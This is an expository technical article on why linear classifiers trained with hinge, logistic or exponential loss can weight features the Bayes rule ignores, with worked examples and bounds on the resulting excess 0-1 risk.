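# Why linear classifiers trained with hinge, logistic or exponential loss use features the Bayes rule ignores, and what this costs in error

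## The Bayes rule, the 0-1 loss and the losses used in its place

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes by adding up weighted features. A spam filter, for example, might count certain words in a message, multiply each count by a weight, add the results to a constant, and file the message as spam if the total is positive. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) produce linear classifiers, as does boosting, which takes a weighted vote of many simple classifiers. Most users of these methods want as few wrong predictions as possible, but each method minimises a convex substitute for the number of wrong predictions. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, the SVM uses the hinge loss, and AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, uses the exponential loss.

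Replacing the 0-1 loss with the hinge, logistic or exponential loss makes training practical and often does little harm. But the trained classifier can put weight on features that the Bayes rule, the most accurate possible classifier, ignores. Some of these weights don't increase the error rate, while others cause errors that different weights would avoid.

### Labels, scores and errors

Each case has features x and a label y, which is either +1 or −1. Two cases with identical features can have different labels, so the features usually determine only the probability of each label. The probability that the label is +1 given x is η(x).

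The Bayes rule predicts +1 when η(x) exceeds 1/2 and −1 when η(x) is below 1/2. The 0-1 risk of a classifier is the probability that it predicts the wrong label, and no classifier has a lower 0-1 risk than the Bayes rule. Even so, where η(x) = 0.9 the Bayes rule predicts +1 and is wrong one time in ten, and no classifier can do better there using x alone. A classifier's error rate is therefore a poor measure of how well training went. A better measure is the excess 0-1 risk, which is the classifier's 0-1 risk minus that of the Bayes rule.

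A linear classifier computes a score, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, and predicts its sign. Here w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is the intercept, which lets the boundary between the two predictions lie away from the origin. The margin of a case is its label times its score, y·f(x), so the prediction is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Multiplying the weights and the intercept by ten multiplies every margin by ten but changes no prediction.

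The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average over the distribution is the 0-1 risk. Finding the linear classifier that minimises this risk is NP-hard in general (recalled in Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012, *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*), so no algorithm is expected to do it efficiently on every data set. Gradient methods do not help either, because the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and its gradient does not show which way to move the weights (Cheng and Duchi, 2025, *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*).

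### The three surrogate losses

A surrogate loss is a convex function φ of the margin that training minimises in place of the 0-1 loss. With m for the margin, the three common ones are:

- hinge loss: φ(m) = max(0, 1 − m)
- logistic loss: φ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))
- exponential loss: φ(m) = e^(−m)

All three are large for badly wrong predictions and shrink as the margin grows. To see what minimising them does, it helps to follow Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, and look at a single point x in isolation, as if the score there could be any number s. The label is +1 with probability η, which gives margin s, and −1 with probability 1 − η, which gives margin −s. The expected loss at that point is therefore

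η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s).

For the hinge loss and a score s between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 − (2η − 1)s. If η is above 1/2, this falls linearly until s = 1. Past 1 the expected loss is (1 − η)(1 + s), which rises with s, so the minimum is at s = 1. By symmetry, the minimum is at s = −1 when η is below 1/2. The score that minimises the expected hinge loss is therefore the sign of 2η − 1, which is the prediction of the Bayes rule.

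The logistic loss is smooth, so calculus finds its minimum. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to s is

[−η + (1 − η)e^s] / (1 + e^s),

and it equals zero when e^s = η/(1 − η). The minimising score is log(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of the label being +1.

For the exponential loss, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (1998), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, set the derivative −ηe^(−s) + (1 − η)e^s to zero. This gives e^(2s) = η/(1 − η), so the minimising score is half the log-odds.

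When η = 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1, so the expected hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1, the logistic loss at log 9 ≈ 2.20, and the exponential loss at half of that, about 1.10. The table gives the expected value of each loss at several scores.

| Score at the point | 0-1 loss | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 2.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
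| 1 | 0.10 | **0.20** | 0.41 | 0.603 |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.40 | **0.600** |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | **0.33** | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.05 |

The 0-1 column changes only where the score changes sign, because any positive score gives the same prediction and the same one error in ten. The surrogates also depend, sometimes strongly, on the size of the score. A score of 3 predicts the likelier label and a score of −1 predicts the other one, but the exponential loss at 3 is not far below its value at −1. This is because one case in ten has label −1, and its exponential loss at a score of 3 is e³, or about 20.

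The losses also differ in how the minimising score changes with η. At η = 0.6, the Bayes rule still predicts +1 and the hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1, as before. The minimising score has dropped from 2.20 to 0.41 for the logistic loss and from 1.10 to 0.20 for the exponential loss. At η = 1, where the label is certain, the hinge loss is zero at any score of 1 or more, but the other two losses have no minimum and keep falling as the score grows.

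This sensitivity to the size of the score also appears in training. Hastie and colleagues (2009), in *Boosting and Additive Trees*, ran AdaBoost on 2,000 simulated cases. After about 250 rounds the classifier labelled every training case correctly, so the 0-1 loss on those cases was zero. The exponential loss kept falling because further rounds enlarged the margins. Errors on new cases also kept falling after round 250, so a response to the size of the score is not always harmful.

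Authors scale these losses differently. In *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods*, Zhang, Dai and Jordan (2012) write the exponential loss as e^(−m/2), which puts its minimum at the full log-odds. Hastie and colleagues write the logistic loss as log(1 + e^(−2m)), which puts its minimum at half the log-odds. Neither choice affects the sign of the minimising score, but comparing the sizes of weights across papers requires knowing which version each paper uses.

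For every η other than 1/2, all three minimising scores have the same sign as the Bayes rule, a property statisticians call calibration. If training could set the score at each x separately, the choice among these losses would not affect the error. But a linear classifier uses one set of weights to produce the scores at every x, so a change in the weights that brings the score closer to its minimising value at some points may change its sign at others.

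### Two kinds of ignored feature

A feature is ignored if its value never changes the prediction of the Bayes rule, and core otherwise. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) gives a precise test that works for any classifier. A classifier does not use a feature if, with the other features held fixed, replacing the feature's value with an independent draw from its own distribution changes the prediction with probability zero.

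The test works only if there is a single Bayes rule. If one feature is an exact copy of another, a classifier could use either and do equally well, so nothing determines which one is core. Nilsson and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the features can take every combination of values and that η(x) equals 1/2 with probability zero. Noisy measurements usually meet both conditions.

One reason the Bayes rule ignores a feature is that the feature adds no information about the label once the core features are known. This is true of pure noise, but it can also be true of a feature strongly correlated with the label. In an example from Nilsson and colleagues, x₁ is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 2/3, and x₂ is x₁ plus more noise with the same standard deviation. Predicting the label from x₂ alone gives about 14% errors, against about 7% from x₁ alone. But the log-odds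 given both features are 4.5·x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂, because x₂ is related to the label only through x₁.

Other ignored features do carry information of their own. They change how confident a prediction should be, but never which label is likelier. Suppose, as an invented example, that a medical test comes back positive (x = +1) or negative (x = −1), and that z records whether the patient smokes (1 for yes, 0 for no). The probability of illness is:

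| | Smoker (z = 1) | Non-smoker (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Negative test | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A doctor deciding how urgently to treat a patient would want to know whether the patient smokes. But the Bayes rule uses only the test result, because illness is the more likely label after a positive result and health after a negative one, for smokers and nonsmokers alike.

In this example, the logistic and exponential losses put weight on smoking (z), which the Bayes rule ignores, but the hinge loss need not. A linear score can match the log-odds exactly in all four cells, so logistic regression with unlimited data gives −0.90 + 1.30x + 1.79z. The exponential loss gives half that score. The hinge loss is lowest when the score is +1 after every positive test and −1 after every negative one, and f = x achieves this with no weight on z.

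A non-zero weight on a feature the Bayes rule ignores is called a spurious weight. The logistic classifier in this example has a spurious weight of 1.79, which is larger than its weight on the test. It still makes no more errors than the Bayes rule, because its score has the right sign in all four cells, so a large spurious weight alone does not show that a classifier makes extra errors. The name "spurious" is also slightly misleading here, since the logistic score gives the correct probability of illness for every patient.

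Kohavi and John concluded in 1997 that the Bayes rule needs every feature that carries information found in no other feature. Nilsson and colleagues refuted this with an example that has a single feature x between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x/2. The feature is the only source of information about the label, but η(x) is below 1/2 everywhere except at x = 1, so the Bayes rule always predicts −1. Nilsson and colleagues also show that any model meant to estimate the probabilities correctly does need such a feature, so whether to keep it depends on whether the user wants probabilities or only labels.

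### The Bayes rule and the best linear classifier

The Bayes rule's decision boundary can have any shape. When no flat boundary separates the region where η(x) is above 1/2 from the region where it is below, the best linear classifier, meaning the one with the lowest 0-1 risk, has a higher 0-1 risk than the Bayes rule. Bartlett and colleagues split the excess 0-1 risk into the gap between the trained classifier and the best one in its class, and the gap between that best classifier and the Bayes rule. A better loss or more data can shrink only the first gap.

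Even the best linear classifier may need a feature that the Bayes rule ignores. Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let the label be their product. The Bayes rule multiplies them and never errs. A linear classifier on x₁ and x₂ gets at most three of the four combinations right, so it errs at least 25% of the time. Add a feature z that equals the label in a random 90% of cases. The Bayes rule ignores z, because x₁ and x₂ already determine the label. A linear classifier that follows z errs only 10% of the time, so the best linear classifier on all three features must put weight on z. That weight is spurious by the definition above, but no surrogate loss causes it, and deleting z would raise the best linear classifier's error from at most 10% to 25%.

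Several well-known negative results about surrogate losses compare the trained classifier with the best linear classifier, which limits their use for studying ignored features. Ben-David and colleagues prove one such result with a single feature, x. In a numerical example of their construction, 90% of cases lie close to zero, half at x = 0.05 with label +1 and half at x = −0.05 with label −1. The other 10% lie far out on the wrong side, half at x = −1 with label +1 and half at x = 1 with label −1. The best linear classifier predicts the sign of x and errs on the 10%. But a positive weight gives the near cases small positive margins and the far cases negative margins twenty times as large. All three surrogate losses are lower with a negative weight, so the trained classifier errs on 90% of cases.

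This failure is severe, but it doesn't come from using a feature the Bayes rule ignores. The only feature, x, is a core one, and training gives it a weight of the wrong sign. The Bayes rule makes no errors here because x determines the label, but its predictions run plus, minus, plus, minus as x increases, which no single threshold can reproduce. Ben-David and colleagues note that the theory of calibrated losses applies to linear prediction only when the Bayes rule is linear. In that case, the best linear classifier has the same 0-1 risk as the Bayes rule, and the effect of using ignored features is easiest to isolate.

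### Where spurious weight comes from

Even when the Bayes rule is linear, a trained classifier can acquire spurious weight in three ways. The first is through the population minimiser, the linear score with the lowest expected surrogate loss over the true distribution. Cheng and Duchi prove that its weights can point almost at right angles to those of the Bayes rule, and more data of the same kind would not change that. The second is through training on separable data, which some linear classifier labels without error. Many linear classifiers then fit the data without error, and the standard choice among them, the max-margin classifier, favours high-variance features, which *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) argues tend to be the spurious ones. The third is through sampling error, which arises because the training set is finite. Nilsson and colleagues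 trained linear SVMs on 10 to 100 cases with five copies of the redundant pair described above, and the SVMs trained on all ten features made more errors on average than those trained on only the five core ones.

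## How to turn a weight on an ignored feature into extra errors

A spurious weight, whatever its source, can raise the 0-1 risk only by changing predictions. The number of extra errors depends on how many predictions it changes and on how uncertain the labels are at those points.

### What one changed prediction costs

In the medical example, 40 of every 100 smokers with a negative test are ill. The Bayes rule predicts that all 100 are healthy and makes 40 errors. A classifier that predicts they are all ill makes 60 errors, 20 more than the Bayes rule. Among non-smokers with a negative test, only 10 in 100 are ill, so a classifier that predicts illness for them makes 90 errors instead of 10.

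The same subtraction works at any point x. A prediction of +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and a prediction of −1 is wrong with probability η(x). The Bayes rule picks the smaller of these, so the opposite prediction adds their difference, |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over all points gives

excess 0-1 risk = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · D(x) ],

where D(x) is 1 if the classifier and the Bayes rule disagree at x and 0 if they agree. Bartlett and colleagues, who build their bounds for surrogate losses on this identity, cite a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi for it. It holds for every classifier and every distribution.

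A spurious weight adds no errors unless it changes a prediction, and changed predictions add few errors where η(x) is near 1/2. Changing 100 predictions adds 2 errors on average at η(x) = 0.51 and 98 at η(x) = 0.99.

The identity covers every disagreement with the Bayes rule, including those caused by poor weights on core features. Comparing the classifier with a copy that has one spurious weight set to zero isolates that weight's effect. Wherever the two predictions differ, exactly one matches the Bayes rule. The spurious weight adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error at x if the copy matches, and subtracts it if the original does. In the earlier example of two coin flips and a feature z that equals their product 90% of the time, the weight on z removes more errors than it adds. But if the core weights alone reproduce the Bayes rule, a spurious weight can only add errors.

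### A large weight that changes nothing

Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the log-odds of the label being +1 be 2x₁ + x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Log-odds | η | Cost of changing the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

The log-odds always have the sign of x₁, so the Bayes rule ignores x₂. Logistic regression with unlimited data gives x₂ a weight of 1, half the weight on x₁. The weight on x₂ changes no predictions, like the weight on smoking in the medical example, so the excess 0-1 risk is zero.

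For x₂ to change a prediction, its part of the score must have the opposite sign to the part from x₁ and be larger. A positive weight on x₂ therefore changes no predictions while it is smaller than the weight on x₁. Once it is larger, the classifier follows x₂ and disagrees with the Bayes rule in the two middle rows. Those rows contain half the cases, and disagreeing there raises the probability of error by 0.46, so the error rate jumps from 16% to 39%. The jump is sudden because x₁ never takes a value near zero, where a small contribution from x₂ would be enough to change the prediction.

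### Tilting the boundary between Gaussian features

With continuous features, some cases usually lie close to the boundary, so even a tiny spurious weight changes a few predictions. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the Bayes rule be the sign of x₁. Suppose the trained classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + t·x₂, where t is the weight on x₂ divided by the weight on x₁.

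The Bayes boundary is the line x₁ = 0. The trained boundary passes through the origin at an angle of arctan(t) to that line. The two classifiers disagree in the opposite wedges between these lines. Since the point (x₁, x₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, the wedges contain a share 2·arctan(t)/(2π) = arctan(t)/π of the cases. Vijaykumar and Reich (2022), in *Classification as Direction Recovery*, prove the same formula for any distribution that looks the same after every rotation.

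At t = 0.1, about 3.2% of predictions change. With several independent ignored features, t is the square root of the sum of their squared ratios, because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. One ignored feature with a ratio of 0.05 changes 1.6% of predictions, but a hundred such features give t = 0.5 and change almost 15%. Training on limited data typically produces many small weights of this kind.

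The cost of these changes depends on the labels. Suppose first that each label is the sign of x₁, except that noise flips it with probability e. Then η is either 1 − e or e, and every changed prediction costs 1 − 2e. The excess 0-1 risk is

(1 − 2e)·arctan(t)/π,

which for small t is proportional to t.

Now suppose instead that the log-odds are k·x₁, so that labels are nearly random close to the boundary and more predictable further away. Close to the boundary, |2η − 1| is approximately k|x₁|/2. For a given x₂, the predictions that change are those with x₁ between 0 and −t·x₂, a strip of width t|x₂|. The density of x₁ there is about 1/√(2π), so the strip costs about

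(1/√(2π)) · ∫ (k·u/2) du, with u running from 0 to t|x₂|,

which is k·t²·x₂²/(4√(2π)). The average of x₂² is 1, so the excess 0-1 risk is about

k·t²/(4√(2π)).

The extra error is quadratic in t. Doubling a small t doubles the number of changed predictions. It also doubles their average distance from the boundary, which doubles the average extra error per changed prediction.

The table compares the two cases, with e = 0.22 and k = 2. The Bayes rule errs about 22% of the time in both. The last column comes from integrating the identity numerically.

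| Weight ratio t | Predictions changed | Extra errors, constant label noise | Extra errors, log-odds 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 3.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 8.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 1 | 25.0% | 14.0 points | 9.7 points |

At t = 0.1, the same spurious weight causes about nine times as many extra errors under constant noise, although the Bayes risk and the changed predictions are the same. Neither the size of the weight nor the share of changed predictions is therefore enough to estimate the extra errors. The gap closes as t grows, because more of the changed predictions then lie far from the boundary. A classifier that used only x₂ would be guessing, and its error rate would be 28 percentage points above the Bayes risk in either case.

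### How general the quadratic cost is

The extra error can also be quadratic when the features are not Gaussian. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification*, prove that if each class has a smooth density and a few regularity conditions hold, a small error in the parameters of the Bayes rule raises the 0-1 risk by an amount quadratic in that error. Errors that do not move the boundary, such as multiplying all the weights by a constant, do not raise the risk at this order. For the Gaussian example, their formula again gives k·t²/(4√(2π)). Their *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) uses the expansion to choose which cases to send to a human for labelling, favouring those whose labels help place the boundary.

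Constant label noise falls outside this theorem because η jumps from e to 1 − e at the boundary, so the class densities are not smooth there. A steep but smooth η behaves much like constant noise unless t is very small, since the quadratic formula is accurate only when k·t is small. With k = 100 and t = 0.1, the formula gives 10 points of extra errors, which is impossible when only 3.2% of predictions change. The true figure is about 2.7 points. Labels are uncertain only within about 1/k of the boundary, and most of the changed predictions lie outside that band.

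*On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2023) proves an inequality that covers steep cases like this one. With standard normal features and log-odds of slope k, the distance between the trained and true weight vectors, both scaled to length 1, is at most π times the excess 0-1 risk plus 2√(2π)/k. For k = 100 and t = 0.1, this guarantees at least 1.6 percentage points of extra errors. For k = 2 it guarantees nothing, because the last term is about 2.5 and two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart.

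*Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) considers features with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave, as it is for the normal distribution), scaled to be uncorrelated with equal variances. It shows that the probability that two linear classifiers at a small angle θ disagree beyond a given distance from the boundary falls exponentially as that distance grows relative to θ. So if |2η − 1| grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, the extra error is again of order θ².

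The other result concerns classes of unequal size, for which the Bayes boundary usually lies away from the centre of the data. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) gives a bound on the share of predictions that a small tilt changes when the Bayes rule is the sign of x₁ + c, with c at least 1. The bound is a constant times the angle times the normal density at c. At c = 2 and t = 0.1, the share is about 0.4%, compared with 3.2% for a central boundary. But the Bayes rule predicts −1 for only 2.3% of cases, so a low excess 0-1 risk can hide changes that are substantial relative to the rarer prediction.

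### A bound from the angle between two functions

The Gaussian formulas require a known distribution. Vijaykumar and Reich give a bound that holds for any distribution, based on the angle between the score f and the function 2η − 1. They treat the two functions as vectors whose lengths are their root mean squares, so the angle θ satisfies

cos θ = E[f·(2η − 1)] / (RMS of f × RMS of 2η − 1).

If θ is below 90 degrees, the bound is

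excess 0-1 risk ≤ (RMS of 2η − 1) · sin θ.

Wherever f has the wrong sign, f and 2η − 1 lie on opposite sides of zero, so |2η − 1| is no larger than the distance between them. By the identity, the excess 0-1 risk is then at most the average distance, which is at most the root mean square distance. Multiplying f by a positive constant changes no prediction, so the bound also holds for the multiple of f closest to 2η − 1. For that multiple, the root mean square distance is the length of 2η − 1 times sin θ, by the geometry of a right triangle.

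The improvement over a bound on squared error is that a score of the right shape but the wrong size no longer looks bad. But the bound can be very loose. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are uniform on a disc of radius 1 and that 2η − 1 = x₁. For t = 0.1, the bound is 5 percentage points. In this setting, where 2η − 1 is linear and the distribution is the same after every rotation, Vijaykumar and Reich also derive the exact cost, which is

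((1 − cos θ)/2) · E|2η − 1|.

This comes to about 0.1 points. (A remark in the paper's main text omits a factor of π/2, but the derivation in the appendix gives the version above.) For small angles, the bound grows linearly with the angle, while the actual extra error grows quadratically.

A second difficulty is that θ is the angle between the score f and the function 2η − 1, not between weight vectors. Under constant label noise with Gaussian features, 2η − 1 is a step function, which no linear score can match. Even the score f = x₁, which has no spurious weight and makes no extra errors, is at an angle of 37 degrees to it. With e = 0.22, the bound at that angle allows 34 percentage points of extra errors. A large angle is therefore weak evidence that an ignored feature is causing extra errors, but a small angle does guarantee that any such errors are limited.

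### Low-noise conditions

Much of the looseness comes from not knowing how many cases have η near 1/2. A low-noise condition, also called a margin condition, limits that number. In the form used by Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, it requires constants C and β such that, for every u > 0,

P(0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ u) ≤ C·u^β.

A larger β means fewer cases with nearly random labels. When the log-odds are k·x₁ and x₁ is standard normal, β is 1 and the constant is of order 1/k, as Hsu and Mazumdar note. Under constant label noise, no case has η near 1/2, so the condition holds for every β. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) studies a simpler condition that covers the constant-noise case: |2η(x) − 1| is at least some h > 0 at every point. Changing the Bayes rule's prediction at any point then raises the probability of error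 there by at least h.

These conditions limit the damage when the estimated probabilities are accurate. Suppose a classifier estimates η to within δ at every point and predicts the label it estimates to be more likely. It can disagree with the Bayes rule only where η is within δ of 1/2. Each disagreement raises the probability of error at that point by at most 2δ, and the share of cases in that range is at most C·δ^β, so the excess 0-1 risk is at most 2C·δ^(1+β). This is the main step in Audibert and Tsybakov's argument, which also allows for rare larger errors in the estimate. With β = 1, the bound is quadratic in δ.

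The same conditions also set a minimum cost for a given number of changed predictions. The cheapest predictions to change are those with η closest to 1/2, and under a low-noise condition there are only so many of them. In the Gaussian example with k = 2, changing the cheapest 3.2% of predictions would cost about 0.06 points. The tilted boundary costs about three times as much, because it changes some predictions further out and leaves some closer ones alone. In general, Bartlett and colleagues show that the low-noise condition is equivalent to

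share of changed predictions ≤ c·(excess 0-1 risk)^α, with α = β/(1 + β).

When β = 1, α is 1/2, and the excess 0-1 risk is at least proportional to the square of the share of predictions changed. When η is bounded away from 1/2, α is 1 and the relation is linear. The Gaussian table shows both patterns.

Vijaykumar and Reich combine this condition with the angle bound, which raises the bound's right-hand side to the power 1 + α and multiplies it by a constant that depends on the distribution. In the disc example α is 1/2, so for small tilts the bound shrinks like t^1.5 instead of t. The true extra error shrinks faster still, like t². Under constant label noise the power rises to 2, but this does not make the extra error from a tilt quadratic, because the angle between a linear score and the step function never gets close to zero.

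### When the distribution changes after training

The relation between an ignored feature and the label often changes in new data. The identity still gives the extra error, as long as the average, η and the Bayes rule all refer to the new distribution.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, that the label is x₁ with 10% of labels flipped at random, and that training produces the score x₁ + 2x₂. The classifier then predicts x₂, while the Bayes rule predicts x₁. Where they disagree, the classifier errs with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, an increase of 0.8. If x₂ equals x₁ in 95% of the training cases, the excess 0-1 risk is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percentage points, and the classifier looks nearly optimal. If x₂ equals x₁ in only 10% of later cases, the excess is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 points, even though the weights and the Bayes rule haven't changed. Experiments on spurious correlations often impose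 this kind of shift in how frequently the two features agree.

A change in the spread of an ignored feature can do similar harm. In the Gaussian example with k = 2 and t = 0.1, making the standard deviation of x₂ ten times larger has the same effect as raising t to 1. The extra errors rise from 0.2 to 9.7 points, even though x₂ is still independent of x₁ and the label.

The features can also keep their distribution while η changes. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) calls this posterior drift. The classifier's predictions then stay the same, but each disagreement with the Bayes rule can add a different amount of error. If the labels in the Gaussian example become exactly the sign of x₁, the 3.2% of predictions that differ from the Bayes rule's add 3.2 percentage points of error instead of 0.2.

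Posterior drift can also leave a spurious weight harmless. If the log-odds change from 2x₁ + x₂ to 2x₁ − x₂ in the example with two ±1 features, the logistic classifier's probabilities become wrong, but its predictions still match the Bayes rule. If they change to 2x₁ + 3x₂, the Bayes rule predicts from the sign of x₂, and the old classifier's error rate is 23 percentage points higher than the Bayes rule's. Deleting x₂ from the classifier would not prevent these extra errors, because x₂ has become a core feature and its weight is now too small.

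## When the population minimiser leaves an ignored feature out, and when it does not

The formulas for extra errors take a classifier's weights as given. It is easiest to determine whether training produces a spurious weight when data is unlimited and training finds the population minimiser. Let x₁ stand for one or more core features and x₂ for one ignored feature. We can then tell from the sign of one derivative whether x₂ gets a nonzero weight.

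### The first-order test

The population minimiser uses x₂ if adding a tiny multiple of x₂ to the best score that uses only core features, f(x) = w·x₁ + b, lowers the expected loss. If the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weight on x₂ is zero at f, then f is already a minimiser, because the expected loss is convex in the weights and its derivatives with respect to the core weights and the intercept are also zero.

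At a point x, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the score is

r(x) = η(x)·φ′(f(x)) − (1 − η(x))·φ′(−f(x)).

A weight on x₂ shifts the score at x in proportion to x₂, so x₂ can stay out exactly when

E[x₂·r(x)] = 0.

The derivative for the intercept is zero at the minimum, so r averages to zero and the test is whether x₂ is uncorrelated with r. For the logistic loss, r(x) is the predicted probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)) minus the true probability η(x). An ignored feature therefore gets a positive weight if the core-only model's probabilities tend to be too low where x₂ is high. Cheng and Duchi use a multiclass version of this condition to find where logistic regression goes wrong. For the exponential loss, r(x) is (1 − η)e^f − ηe^(−f). The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, where its slope can take any value from −1 to 0. In that case x₂ can have zero weight if some choice of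 these slopes makes all the derivatives zero.

The derivative splits into two parts with different causes. Let g(x₁) be the mean of x₂ given x₁, minus the best linear approximation to that mean. The linear part drops out because the core weights and the intercept already account for it, which leaves

E[x₂·r(x)] = E[g(x₁)·r(x)] + E[(φ′(f) + φ′(−f))·Cov(x₂, η | x₁)].

The term with g is non-zero only if x₂ follows a curve in x₁ that a linear score cannot reproduce. The term with the covariance is non-zero only if x₂ still predicts the label once x₁ is known. For the logistic loss, φ′(f) + φ′(−f) is always −1, so the covariance term is minus the average covariance.

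### Why a convex loss has no use for noise

Suppose neither cause is present, so that the label is independent of x₂ given x₁, and the mean of x₂ given x₁ has the form a + c·x₁. Then any convex loss that has a minimiser has one that omits x₂.

To prove this, take any score w₁·x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and replace x₂ by its mean given x₁. The result is

f̄ = (w₁ + w₂c)·x₁ + (b + w₂a),

which is a linear score without x₂. Now fix x₁ and the label y. Knowing y does not change the mean of x₂, so the original margin y·f averages to y·f̄. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

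E[φ(y·f) | x₁, y] ≥ φ(y·f̄).

Averaging over x₁ and y shows that the expected loss of f̄ is no higher than that of the original score. Given x₁, the feature x₂ only adds noise to the margin, and noise cannot lower the expected value of a convex loss.

If the loss is strictly convex, as the logistic and exponential losses are, and x₂ is not an exact linear function of x₁, the inequality is strict for some cases, so every minimiser omits x₂. The hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1, so it can also have minimisers that use x₂. The proof also needs an intercept to absorb the constant w₂a. Without an intercept, even a feature that always equals 1 would get a nonzero weight whenever the best boundary does not pass through the origin.

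The redundant pair from Nilsson and colleagues meets both conditions, since x₂ is x₁ plus noise and its mean given x₁ is x₁. With unlimited data, the weight on x₂ is zero even though x₂ is strongly correlated with the label. An ignored feature that is independent of both x₁ and the label also gets zero weight, whatever its distribution. If x₁ is a single feature with only two values, the mean of x₂ given x₁ is always linear in x₁, because a straight line passes through any two points.

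The requirement on the label excludes ignored features that change η(x), such as smoking in the medical example.

### Labels that depend on one linear index

Statisticians found a general version of this result while studying regressions with a wrong link function, the curve that turns a linear score into a probability. Suppose η(x) = h(β·x) for some unknown function h, so that the features affect the label only through β·x. If h is increasing and crosses 1/2, the Bayes rule is linear and ignores every feature whose entry in β is zero. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, studied when estimates in discrete choice models remain consistent despite a wrong link function.

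Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, prove that the fitted weights are a multiple of β, even if the assumed link is wrong, under three conditions. The loss must be convex in the score, the expected loss must have a proper minimiser, and the mean of every linear combination of the features, given β·x, must be linear in β·x. The Jensen argument explains why, with β·x in place of x₁. Replacing each score with its mean given β·x does not increase the expected loss, and that mean is a multiple of β·x plus a constant.

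Elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate normal, have a density that is constant on ellipsoids, and they satisfy the condition on the means for every β. Rescaling the features turns the ellipsoids into spheres. On a sphere, once one coordinate is fixed, the others are symmetric about zero, so their mean is zero, which is a linear function of the fixed coordinate. Vijaykumar and Reich give a different proof for distributions that rotation leaves unchanged. Rotating the weights around the axis β doesn't change the expected loss, so a unique minimiser must lie on that axis.

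*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) applies the idea to data in which m people label each case. Training on the majority vote instead of the individual labels makes the link steeper than the logistic one. If the part of the features at right angles to β is independent of the index, the logistic regression weights grow roughly in proportion to √m, but their direction stays the same. The gradient calculation is the same first-order test, in which the slope r depends only on the index and so is uncorrelated with everything independent of the index.

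A minimiser that gives ignored features zero weight can still be wrong elsewhere, mainly in its intercept. Let x₁ be standard normal, and let the label be +1 with probability 0.9 when x₁ exceeds 1 and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Add any number of independent normal features unrelated to the label. Logistic regression gives them all zero weight, but its score is −1.68 + 1.46x₁, which puts the boundary at 1.15 instead of 1. This adds 2.7 percentage points to a Bayes risk of 10%. The error arises because logistic regression fits a smooth curve to a probability that jumps at x₁ = 1. Since the jump is away from the centre of the data, the best-fitting curve crosses 1/2 in the wrong place.

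With three or more classes, the weights on core features can also be wrong. Cheng and Duchi prove that for normally distributed features, changing the label probabilities on an arbitrarily small set can tilt the minimiser of the multi-class logistic loss away from the true weights, even though a linear rule is still optimal. They also show that the fitted weights for such features stay within the space spanned by the true ones. A feature whose true weight is zero for every class therefore still gets zero weight, and the extra errors come from combining the core features in the wrong proportions.

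It is less clear how often real features meet the condition on the means. Counts, skewed measurements and sets of binary features are generally not elliptical. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) shows that least squares can fit the wrong direction when the mean of the features given the index is curved, and it bounds the bias. *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) concludes that misspecified discrete choice models usually give inconsistent estimates. But consistency is a stricter standard than classification needs, since multiplying all the weights by a positive constant makes them inconsistent without changing any prediction.

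### Correct models and Gaussian classes

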